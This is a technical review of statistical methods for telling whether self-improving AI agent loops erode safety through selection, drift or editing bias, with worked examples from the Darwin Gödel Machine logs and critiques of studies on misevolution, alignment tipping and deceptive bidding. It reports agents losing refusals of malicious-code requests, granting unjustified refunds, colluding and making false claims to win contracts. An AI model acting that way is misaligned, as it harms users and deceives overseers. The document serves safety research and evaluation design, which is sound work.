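Leaving out failures can make an effect appear where there is none. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) gives an example from the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). The DGM sometimes gives its editor a general goal instead of a failed task. One such goal is to keep the agent within the amount of text its model can read. Among children that worked well enough to attempt at least 50 tasks, every child made with this goal exceeded the limit less often than its parent. But only 18% of attempts with this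 goal produced a child that worked this well, compared with 40% of other attempts. Across all attempts from parents that could have received the goal, the chance of producing a working child with this improvement was only 3 percentage points higher with the goal than without it (p = 0.36).

### Splitting the change with the Price equation

The Price equation divides the change in a generation's average refusal rate into a part that comes from which candidates had children and a part that comes from how children differ from their parents. Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004), in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, calculate both parts from the records of evolutionary algorithms:

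change in mean = Cov(c, z) / c̄ + Σ(c × Δz) / (N × c̄)

Here z is a candidate's refusal rate, c is its number of children, and c̄ is the average of c over all N candidates. Δz is the average refusal rate of a candidate's children minus the candidate's own.

In the earlier example, four candidates refused 94%, 91%, 88% and 87% of harmful requests, and the loop kept the third. Suppose its four children refuse 90%, 88%, 86% and 85%. The average falls from 90% to 87.25%. The selection term is 88 − 90, or −2 points, and the transmission term is 87.25 − 88, or −0.75 points. Summing each term over all generations splits the whole run's change in the same way.

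Some loops keep old versions alongside new ones. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts a survivor among its own offspring, so an archived agent with two new children has three offspring, one of which is identical to it. For a loop that changes agents in several steps, such as merging two agents' code and then editing the result, Bassett and colleagues' version of the equation has a separate transmission term for each step. The researcher then has to measure safety after each step.

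The split is exact, but the selection term includes drift as well as selection. Over 20 generations of the invented loop with 16 test items, the selection term should total −8.8 points, but chance gives it a standard deviation of about 15 points, so it would be positive in more than a quarter of runs. The transmission term is a better guide to mutation bias because it averages over all 80 edits. If the true bias were −0.5 points per edit, this term should total −10 points, with a standard deviation of about 9.

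Measurement error can also shift some of the measured change from one term to the other. Suppose the probe makes a winner look 3 points safer than it is. This also raises the average of its generation of four by 0.75 points, so the selection term is 2.25 points too high. Over the whole run, the transmission term is 2.25 points too low. With a 100-prompt probe, such errors typically add up to about 12 points over 20 generations. Retesting the winners on many more prompts would roughly halve this total.

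The split also does not identify causes. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of research on group selection, warns that separate terms in an equation need not correspond to separate causal processes. For example, a slow server that lowers scores and raises apparent refusals would contribute to the selection term even if refusing had no effect on scores. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* adds that the equation does not predict the next generation, whose covariance may differ.

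### Shuffling scores within a generation

A permutation test checks whether the link between score and safety is stronger than chance would produce.

1. For each candidate, subtract its generation's average from its score and from its refusal rate.
2. Multiply the two differences and add up the products for all candidates. Call the total T.
3. Randomly reassign the scores among the candidates of each generation and recalculate T.
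4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count the shuffles in which T is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

p = (1 + number of such shuffles) / (1 + total number of shuffles)

The shuffles must stay within a generation, so that unrelated trends over the run don't look like a link between score and safety. In an archive, the most reliable comparison is between children that have the same parent and took the same number of tests. The method fails if each parent has only one child, because there is nothing to shuffle.

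Testing all the candidates gives more evidence than testing only the winners, but one short run still provides little. With 16 test items, a 100-prompt probe and a true correlation of −0.3 between performance and safety, the test would detect the correlation in only about 10% of the invented loop's runs. Rescoring the stored candidates on 256 items would raise this to about a third, though the loop itself selected candidates using the noisier 16-item scores.

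A significant result is evidence that score and safety varied together among the candidates. To conclude that selection changed later generations, the researcher also needs evidence that children inherited the difference. The size of the effect is even harder to estimate. Hu and Tang found that with 16 items, estimates of the score's reliability from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. The true reliability in the invented loop is 0.13, so the error could easily be as large as the true value.

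### Tests from fossils and laboratory lines

Palaeontologists also have to work from one history without a control. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, asked how small a population would have to be for drift to explain an observed change.

1. As before, V_G is the inherited variance and N_e is the effective population size, so drift over t generations has a variance of V_G × t / N_e.
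2. Drift alone moves the average by more than 1.96 standard deviations in 5% of cases.
3. Setting the observed change, d, equal to 1.96 standard deviations and solving for N_e gives:

critical N_e = 3.84 × V_G × t / d²

If the real effective size is larger than this, drift alone is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose the invented agent's refusal rate falls by 20 points in 20 generations. With an inherited variance of 16, the critical size is 3.84 × 16 × 20 / 400, or about 3. A loop with a single incumbent has an effective size of 1, so drift could easily explain the fall. The rate would have to fall by 35 points to rule drift out. If the random steps are constant in log-odds instead, the rate would have to fall from 90% to below about 15%.

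The test assumes that the whole change is inherited, that V_G and N_e stay constant, and that edits have no average effect. A large fall could therefore come from mutation bias instead of selection. A small fall doesn't rule out selection either, because, as Walsh (2015) stresses in *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits*, considerable selection can produce a pattern that such tests fail to distinguish from drift.

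Whether the test points to selection or drift can depend on the assumption about inherited variance. In one of Walsh's examples, a single-celled fossil organism changed in size by about 1.5 standard deviations over roughly 500,000 generations. With a typical heritability, Lande's test gives a critical population size of 260,000, above which drift is unlikely to explain the change. The real population probably exceeded a million, which points to selection. A later version of the test assumes that mutation has had time to set the level of inherited variance, and under that assumption drift could explain the same change.

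Lynch (1988), in *The rate of polygenic mutation*, used the neutral model to estimate how much variance mutation adds from how far laboratory lines diverged. The same method, applied to several unselected lines of agents that start from one founder, would give V_M, the variance from one round of edits.

Walsh describes a test that Lynch published in 1990, which compares an observed rate of change with the rate that mutation and drift would produce. For one line of agents, the comparison is:

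ratio = d² / (V_M × t)

Under drift, the ratio falls between 0.001 and 5.0 in 95% of cases. A higher ratio means the trait changed too much for drift. A lower ratio suggests that something held the trait in place, as Lynch found for the skulls of many mammals. In the invented loop, only a change of more than 40 points or less than about 0.6 points would be unusual under drift. No practical probe could confirm that a refusal rate had changed by less than 0.6 points, so one short run can't show that anything was protecting safety.

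An excursion test by Fred Bookstein, also described by Walsh, uses every step of the history and doesn't require V_G or N_e:

x = largest distance from the starting value / √(sum of the squared steps)

An x above 2.25 suggests that the trait moved in a consistent direction, and an x below 0.62 suggests that it was constrained. The test was designed for long series and often misses real trends. It also works badly with noisy probes, because measurement error adds false jumps to the refusal rate. These jumps enlarge the sum of squared steps, so a drifting trait can look constrained.

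Smoothing the measurements first can create the opposite problem by making the evidence for a trend look too strong. Biologists sometimes replace an animal's measured trait with a statistical prediction of its inherited value, then look for trends in the predictions. *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution*, by Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues, shows that this often exaggerates the evidence for evolutionary change.

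### Simulating edits with no average effect

The formulas work for simple loops. For an archive with unequal parents, failed edits and staged testing, it is easier to simulate the run.

1. Calculate how much children's results differ from their parents' and remove the part that comes from noise: real spread = √(observed spread² − noise²). The noise here is the standard deviation of the difference between two measurements of an unchanged agent.
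2. Give each simulated edit a random effect with this spread and an average of zero.
3. Apply the loop's own rules for choosing parents and keeping candidates, with the same share of working edits and the same noise in the scores.
4. Run the simulation a few thousand times and see where the real result falls among the simulated ones.

A researcher can test a safety trait by keeping the recorded family tree fixed and drawing each edit's effect on safety at random. Repeated draws show how far safety could have moved in that run if edits had no average effect on it and the loop did not select for or against it. If the real change falls outside the simulated range, at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong. The researcher can then add the mutation bias estimated from the transmission term to the simulation and check whether that explains the change.

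The loop does select on the score, so for the score the simulation instead tests whether selection could have produced the observed gain even if the average edit did not raise it.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs reveal

He applied this method to the DGM, where the best agent's score on its SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The public logs cover three versions of the loop, each run on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. In the standard version, agents edit their own code. In the second, the original agent edits all its descendants. The third has no archive and always edits the latest working agent, so it doesn't select on the score.

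He first tested whether showing the editor a failed task helped it fix that failure. The DGM normally picks the task at random from the parent's failures. If the feedback guided the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures. Across 145 eligible edits, children solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other failures 11.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points, so the data show no sign that edits targeted the failures that prompted them.

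The test would have detected a 10-point advantage about 96% of the time, but a 6-point advantage only 72% of the time. The feedback may also have been useful despite this result, because the DGM prompts for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would show no advantage for the chosen failure. In one run, three different failures each led to a proposal to let the editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

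He then compared the scores of parents and children on the SWE-bench tasks they had both attempted. All changes are in percentage points.

| Version of the loop | Average change per edit | Standard deviation | Best score in the real run | Median best score in simulations (5%–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DGM | +1.1 | 7.2 | 50% | 51% (37%–65%) |
| Original agent does all the editing | −0.7 | 6.9 | 39% | 44% (31%–59%) |
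| No archive | +0.1 | 3.3 | 23% | 24% (23%–27%) |

A typical edit in the standard DGM fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Each agent was evaluated only once, so noise could not be measured directly, and the 3.3-point spread in the no-archive run serves as an estimate of it. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed 7.2-point spread leaves a real spread of about 6.4 points. Children inherited most of these differences, since the slope of their scores on their parents' scores was 0.65.

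The simulations combined this spread with an average effect of zero, and the best simulated agent typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result. Selection can therefore raise a score substantially even if edits have no effect on average, as long as some edits help, there is a way to find them, and descendants inherit them.

Bassett and colleagues saw this pattern in a conventional evolutionary algorithm. Recombination and one kind of mutation had average effects close to zero, and selection accounted for nearly all the improvement. But recombination produced a wide spread of results, including exceptional candidates that could be selected. A researcher who recorded only the average effect of each edit would miss recombination's main contribution.

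The close match for the DGM is weaker evidence than it looks, because he took the spread, noise and share of working edits from the same runs that the simulations were meant to explain. He describes the exercise as a check that selection would be sufficient, and it doesn't exclude a real average gain. With 39 edits, the estimate of +1.1 points has a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +3.4. The noise estimate is also uncertain because it comes from agents that solved about a fifth of their tasks, and agents that solve half may vary more.

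The no-archive run gives a tighter limit on the average gain per edit, though for a different set of edits. Its best score in 80 iterations was 23.3%. According to He's simulations, a best score that low would be unlikely if the average edit had gained more than about half a point.

Self-editing had one clear advantage: it kept producing agents that worked, which gave the loop more to select from. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, and the share rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%. He found no evidence that better agents made more valuable edits.

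An edit can also fix the error it targets and still do harm. In a separate experiment, He had Qwen3-4B rewrite its own instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The new instructions fixed that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for the other questions it had got wrong. But they lowered the overall score by an average of 19 points, often because the model had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of its answers.

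The DGM logs record task performance, not refusals or unauthorised actions, so they don't show how the edits affected safety on average. Safety could have declined even if the average effect was zero, because selection would have accumulated any edits that both raised the score and weakened safeguards.

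## Judging published reports that self-improvement erodes safety

Several studies report that agents become less safe as they improve themselves. Most of them measured a real change, but few involved selection among versions of an agent. Five questions help in reading such a report:

1. Did the loop choose among several versions of the agent? If each version had only one successor, the change came from editing, retraining or memory.
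2. What did the loop select on, and could that score reward unsafe behaviour?
3. How many generations and independent runs were there?
4. What was the control: the starting agent, a frozen copy or a neutral run?
5. Which behaviour did the researchers measure, and how large was the probe?

### Misevolution in models, memory, tools and workflows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* covers the widest range of systems. It uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, and looks for it in four parts of an agent.

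The first comparison was between models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding tasks, attempts them and learns from the results. After this training, the share of 400 harmful requests that four Qwen2.5 models answered safely fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Falls of that size are close to the smallest that can be detected with 400 prompts, but a benchmark with about 21,000 prompts showed falls of 5.7 to 9.4 points, so measurement error does not explain them. The two models that specialised in code had refused just under a third of requests for malicious programs before the training, and refused 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards.

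Each of these models had one successor, so the experiment involved no selection among models. It is good evidence that this kind of training tends to reduce safety, a bias comparable to an editor's mutation bias.

The change was larger in the memory tests. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of programming tasks and distilled strategies from them. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, far more than noise could produce. The longer prompt probably did not cause the drop, because *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that extra instructions of the same length had little effect. In that study, agents also became less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time. Neither experiment included selection among agents.

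Another memory test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it began to give unjustified refunds after one such refund had earned a high rating. One event could plausibly change an agent this way, but the evidence is a single run with ten test queries at each checkpoint. The appendix includes a rating prompt that gives high marks only to agents that lie about a product. If the simulated customers used this prompt, they rewarded dishonesty far more than real customers would.

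The tool tests found worrying failure rates, but they can't show that self-improvement made agents less safe, because they didn't compare the agents with earlier versions. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate test of six models, even the best refused to adopt software with hidden malicious code only 7.3% of the time.

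Only the workflow test selected among versions of an agent. A workflow is the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model. A search system called AFlow revised a one-step workflow for 20 iterations on programming problems, and the researchers took the version with the best score. The refusal rate on the 160 malicious-code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

The winning workflow writes three answers and then picks one. If the answers were independent and the picker always preferred an answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three were refusals, which would happen 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the measured rate. Real answers to the same request are correlated, so this effect alone would probably reduce the refusal rate by less. In the published example, the picker also preferred working malicious code to a harmless simulation.

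Choosing the best of several answers is an obvious way to raise a coding score, so other runs might well select the same change. This makes the workflow test the most direct evidence in the study that selection on a score can reduce safety. But it is one run, and the researchers tested only the first and last workflows. The rejected workflows may have been just as unsafe, which would mean that the edits reduced safety rather than the selection among them. Testing the rejected workflows on the same requests and repeating the search with workflows kept at random would both help to settle this.

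### Alignment tipping

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents abandon their training when experience repeatedly rewards them for deviating from it, and that other agents then imitate them. In the experiments, the only thing that changes about the agents is their record of past actions and rewards.

In the single-agent experiment, the agents had been trained to use a coding tool on mathematical problems. Using the tool reduced the reward by 0.7 units and reasoning without it reduced the reward by 0.2, so agents earned more reward on easy problems by skipping the tool. After up to five rounds of easy problems, the agents were given 157 hard ones. The table shows the percentage of hard problems on which they used the tool and the percentage they solved.

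| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, five rounds | Solved, no history | Solved, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on preferred answers | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with rewards for tool use | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

With 157 problems, such a test reliably detects only changes of about 11 points or more. Tool use fell by much more than that in the Qwen models. The drop in accuracy is clear only for the two models that had extra training, and even there the margin is small.

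The experiment's control was an agent with no history. A control agent with an equally long history of hard problems, or of irrelevant text, would have shown whether the easy problems caused the change. The experiment also measured tool use, which is only a stand-in for safety. It is good evidence that a few rewarded experiences can override a trained habit, but it doesn't show that they override refusals.

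To study imitation, Han and colleagues had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game for three rounds. Collusion was rewarded only if enough agents joined in, and every agent saw what the others had done. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same learning process could increase or reduce collusion, depending on what the game rewarded.

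These results come from few games. With a threshold of four, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, which matches 43 of the 56 decisions that seven games of eight agents would produce. After the first round, the agents in a game react to a shared history, so the number of independent observations is closer to seven than to 56. It is also debatable whether colluding was harmful. In the example prompt, it means investing in a shared pool, and everybody gains if enough agents invest.

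A third experiment had agents bargain for six rounds on behalf of an assigned side. Untrained models increasingly made proposals that went against their side, but a model trained to keep to its role rarely did so in any round.

### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated readers chose between them, and the model trained on the majority's choice. One version also learned to predict the readers' comments. This method selects among messages, then trains a single successor in one round, much as in the value-dynamics project.

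The table gives the percentage of messages that a judge model flagged, before training and after training on both choices and comments.

| Behaviour | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist election messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
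| Social-media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. Each test had 1,024 items. If the messages are treated as independent, only the two changes in that row are more than twice their standard error, and they go in opposite directions.

The overall pattern is stronger evidence than most of the individual results. El and Zou report increases in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, which would be unlikely if rises and falls were equally common. But the combinations aren't independent, because several share the same messages and trained model.

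The untrained model was the only control for safety, so the increases could come from self-training in general rather than from the audience's preferences. One Qwen version trained only on the readers' choices became barely more persuasive in sales, with a win rate 0.08 points above an even split. Its misrepresentation rate still rose by 57%, from 0.9% to 1.4%. Either that rise was noise or something other than success with the audience caused it. A suitable neutral control would train the model on one message picked at random from each pair.

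Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents change their own instructions instead of their weights. Six models competed for contracts in 50 scenarios, reflected on a bidding session and rewrote their instructions once. Where the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims. *Evolving Deception* calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which is one that rare alternatives can't displace from a population. The experiment can't test that, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no population of agents reproduced. Even before the rewrite, when the rules didn't mention deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-turn sessions. The study uses "neutral" to mean reflection without guidance rather than random survival.

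### Does competition remove safer agents?

The June 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that competition among agents eliminates the safe variants. The argument is sound if caution lowers an agent's score, because cautious agents then leave fewer descendants.

The survey compares the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. Suppose a population is split evenly between two lines of agents, one that refuses 95% of harmful requests and one that refuses 75%, for an average of 85%. If both refusal rates rise by 2 points but the less safe line grows to 80% of the population, the average falls to 81%. In the Price equation, selection contributes −6 points and transmission +2. A developer who checked only whether each agent was safer than its parent would miss the decline.

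The best experimental support comes from the market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, where selection on cost made accuracy collapse, but accuracy isn't a safety trait.

Other parts of the survey's case are weaker. It cites alignment tipping as confirmation that small disturbances compound into severe misalignment, but collusion in Han and colleagues' games died down when it was hard to achieve. The survey also calculates that losing 1% of safety per generation would compound to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6), but the 1% is an assumption. At that rate, a greedy loop that replaced its incumbent twice in 20 rounds would lose only 2%.

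The October 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, is more cautious. It concludes that the existing evidence doesn't establish how common safety drift is when nobody is attacking the agent. It calls selecting useful updates "a possible mechanism" of drift, but doesn't accept that usefulness and safety must conflict.

This caution is reasonable. Many of the experiments put agents in situations where unsafe or untrained behaviour was rewarded, so they show what can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Most ran each condition only once. Some behaviours improved, such as Llama's social-media disinformation and collusion at high thresholds. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) add in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that the descendants inherited them. The agents may share a model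 or an environment that causes the failure.

Drift could still be common, since we lack evidence about how often it happens. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, agents that stored notes became less safe in every comparison, and no model returned to its original level of safety in the household tests. Current evidence firmly shows that memory and retraining can erode safety in the systems researchers have tested. Selection among agents could plausibly do the same, but researchers have hardly tested it.

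### Why the cause matters

An agent that used to refuse 99% of requests for malicious code and now refuses 54% is more dangerous, whether the change came from selection, memory or chance. That drop is reason enough to test every new version and hold back any that has become less safe. But measuring the drop without finding its cause doesn't show a developer how to prevent the same change in the next version.

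In the invented loop, selection and mutation bias both lower the refusal rate. Choosing tasks on which caution doesn't lower the score would remove only the loss from selection, and a better editor would remove only the loss from mutation bias. If the fall came from drift, neither change would help much, but keeping more parents would make a large fall less likely. If it came from a noisy probe, as the ten-point drop in *Phantom Gains* apparently did, the agent would need no repair.

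The experiments with remedies support this. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. That instruction would do nothing for a model whose weights had changed. Extra safety training for one such model raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with 400 prompts. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, notes about refusing harmful tasks also made agents safer, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

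Better edits may not help when selection causes the loss of safety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* that ranking programs on outdated scores kept unsafe ones in use in 22 of 48 runs, even though the archive in each of those runs already held a correct alternative.

The table lists the source of change in each report and the conclusion that its control allows.

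| Study | Source of change | Control | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Agent May Misevolve*, model | Retraining | Model before training | Self-training made the tested models less safe |
| Same study, memory | Stored strategies | Agent without them | Refusals fell sharply in one coding agent |
| Same study, tools | No change measured | None | Agents often create or accept unsafe tools |
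| Same study, workflow | Edits and selection on a coding score | Starting workflow | Refusals fell in one run, and selection may have contributed |
| *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* | Stored notes | No notes, and extra text of equal length | The content of the notes made agents less safe |
| Han and colleagues, tool use | Record of past rewards | Agent with no record | Tool use fell, but the cause could be the record's content or its length |
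| Han and colleagues, collusion | Shared record of a game | First round | Collusion rose or fell depending on how easily it succeeded |
| El and Zou | Training on preferred messages | Untrained model | Harmful content tended to rise, with one clear increase and one decrease |
| Ying and colleagues | One rewrite of the instructions | Agent before the rewrite | Reflection can make deceptive bids more successful |
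| Pilgrim and colleagues | Selection on cost | Neutral runs | Selection lowered accuracy, which was not part of the score |

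## Adding safety to the selection rule

A loop that measures safety can also select on it. Breeders have two main ways to select on several traits. A selection index combines the traits into one weighted total, while a minimum standard discards every candidate that falls below a set level on a trait, however good its other traits are. Either way, measuring the result requires a second probe that the loop doesn't use.

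Selecting directly for safety can work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evolutionary search that improved the safety of multi-agent scaffolds by 79.4%. But selecting for safety alone is rarely an option. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search that did so produced agents that were secure on tasks they failed to solve.

### Weighting score and safety

An index of a candidate's score and refusal rate has the form:

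index = score + w × refusal rate

If a developer can say how much a point of each trait is worth, there is a formula for the best weights. Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, in *Multiple Trait Selection*, give it in matrix form:

b = P⁻¹Ga

Here b is the list of weights, a is the list of values, G contains the inherited variances and covariances, and P contains the measured ones. Noise makes the entries in P larger, so a noisy trait gets less weight. The response in each trait is i × Gb / √(b′Pb), where i is the selection intensity.

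Few developers could put a price on a refusal. A restricted index avoids the question by holding one trait constant while improving the other.

1. Safety doesn't respond to selection if the index has no covariance with true safety.
2. That covariance is r × (spread in performance) × (spread in safety) + w × (spread in safety)², where r is the inherited correlation and both spreads are inherited standard deviations.
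3. Setting it to zero and solving for w gives:

w = −r × (spread in performance / spread in safety)

For the invented loop, w is 0.3 × 3/4, or 0.225. The table shows the response per generation, in percentage points, with 256 test items and a 100-prompt safety probe for every candidate.

| Weight on refusal rate | Gain in true performance | Change in refusal rate from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
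| 0.225 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 2.2 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | +2.3 |

Stopping selection from eroding safety reduces the performance gain by only about 8%. A weight of 0.34 would also cancel a mutation bias of −0.5 points per generation.

The weight depends on r, which is hard to estimate from a short run. If the true r were −0.6, a weight of 0.225 would only reduce the loss from 2.1 to 1.1 points per generation. It is safer to set the weight too high than too low.

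An index also lets performance compensate for any lack of safety. With a weight of 0.225 on safety, a candidate that refuses harmful requests 20 points less often than its rival still wins if it scores 5 points higher on performance.

### Setting a minimum standard

A minimum standard rules out that trade. The loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass the safety test, so fewer candidates compete on performance. If n of the four candidates pass, the selection intensity is that of the best of n. Averaging over the possible values of n gives the following figures.

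| Share of candidates that pass | Selection intensity on the score | Generations in which none passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.03 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.01% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 41% |

A safety standard that most candidates meet only slightly weakens selection on performance, but one that half of them fail removes about half of that selection. This assumes that passing is unrelated to the performance score. If safer candidates tend to score lower, the standard weakens selection on performance more.

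*A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) showed that selecting on an index never yields less total value than setting minimum standards. For two uncorrelated traits of equal importance, the index gains 18% more when breeders keep half of the animals and 9% more when they keep 5%. If the traits have a measured correlation of −0.5 and breeders keep half of the animals, the advantage rises to 43%. But when one trait is four times as important as the other, the advantage is only about 3%.

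Well-chosen minimum standards can do almost as well as an index over many generations. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* (Batista, Gaynor and colleagues, 2021) simulated 20 cycles of plant breeding for two traits with a genetic correlation of −0.5. The two methods led to similar gains, except that the index gained 4% more when selection was almost perfectly accurate. In that case, the correlation also became 64% more unfavourable under the index and 29% more unfavourable under minimum standards. If the same happens in an archive of agents, a weight on safety that holds it steady at the start will later be too low.

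Minimum standards save effort when a trait is hard to measure, because breeders don't have to measure it in every plant. A self-improvement loop can likewise score all four candidates, run the safety test on the best scorer, and test the next best only if that one fails. The winner is the same as if the loop had tested all four. If 80% of candidates pass, the loop runs about 1.25 safety tests per generation on average instead of 4.

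An index therefore suits behaviour that varies by degree and is easy to measure in every candidate, such as how an agent handles borderline requests. A minimum standard is better for behaviour that no gain in performance would excuse, such as deleting files without permission. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) instead sets the minimum standard for usefulness and minimises security risk subject to it, so an agent can't look safe by doing nothing.

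The methods can also be combined. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. At the end, it discards any candidate that is worse than the starting agent on task performance or safety, and uses the starting agent if none are left. With the same number of attempts, this achieved higher task scores than selecting by a fixed weighted sum. But each search was for a single query, so the experiments don't show what would happen if changes lasted over generations.

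### How often an unsafe candidate passes

Suppose a candidate must complete 60 independent prompts without a failure to pass. A candidate that fails on 5% of prompts passes with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. But the invented loop tests up to 80 candidates in a run. If all 80 were this unsafe, about 3.7 would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be 98%.

This is the worst case. If only 1% of the 80 candidates were unsafe, the expected number of false passes would be 0.04. The standard would still help against the occasional edit that removes a safeguard. Even if such edits always scored highest, it would reduce the chance of keeping at least one over 20 generations from 55% to about 4%.

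Lower failure rates are much harder to detect.

| True failure rate | Passes 60 prompts | Passes 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 89% |
| 1% | 55% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.2% | Less than 0.001% |

A candidate that fails 1% of the time is more likely than not to pass 60 prompts, and, as the threshold model for rare failures implies, passing them is weak evidence about its underlying tendency to fail.

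The way to reach 120 prompts with the fewest extra prompts is to run a second, confirming test only on the candidate about to replace the incumbent. In the worst case above, only about 0.17 unsafe candidates would pass both tests on average. Confirming one winner per generation takes at most 1,200 extra prompts over 20 generations, compared with 4,800 for doubling the test for all 80 candidates.

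The confirming test needs fresh prompts, because a candidate that passed the first 60 by luck will probably pass them again, and so will its descendants. Candidates in the same generation can share a set, so the loop needs only one new set per generation. Retesting the incumbent on each new set gives another chance to catch an earlier false pass.

With 60 rewordings of one request instead of 60 independent prompts, the real chance of a false pass would be much higher than 4.6%.

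### What PACE guarantees

A fixed test can waste evaluations on candidates that are obviously better or worse. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that can stop early. It compares a candidate with the incumbent as follows:

1. Run both on the same items and ignore any item that both get right or both get wrong.
2. Start with one unit of imaginary money. On each remaining item, bet half of it on the candidate. The money grows by half if the candidate was right and shrinks by half if the incumbent was.
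3. Accept the candidate if the money reaches 20 units. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The false-acceptance rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the test stops. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a candidate.

ZayxShawn tried this on small Qwen2.5 models that were revising their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement. Greedy acceptance made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE made fewer than one. But PACE can miss smaller gains. When removing the instruction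 was worth only about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained 18 and PACE gained 14.

The 5% limit applies to each decision rather than the whole run, so eighty useless candidates could still produce up to four false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee also fails if a loop reuses its items or picks the best of several candidates before testing. None of the stricter rules they ran over whole loops reliably beat greedy acceptance.

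PACE also tests whether a candidate is better than the incumbent, whereas a safety test should usually accept one that is just as safe. Allowing a small loss fixes this, but the losses can add up. If each new version may be 1 point less safe than the last, 20 replacements can lower safety by 20 points without breaking the rule. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites research on medical software updates in which this is called "bio-creep". Comparing every candidate with the founder, or with a fixed standard, prevents it.

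### Limiting the risk over a whole run

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of any false acceptance in a run by dividing a total error budget, δ, among the tests. One possible limit for test number k is:

limit for test k = δ / (k(k + 1))

These limits add up to at most δ however long the run lasts. With δ = 5%, the first test may wrongly accept a candidate at most 2.5% of the time, and the tenth only 0.045%. If the number of tests is known in advance, an equal split is simpler. For 80 candidates, each test gets 5%/80, or 0.0625%. Catching a candidate that fails 5% of the time would then take 144 prompts instead of 60.

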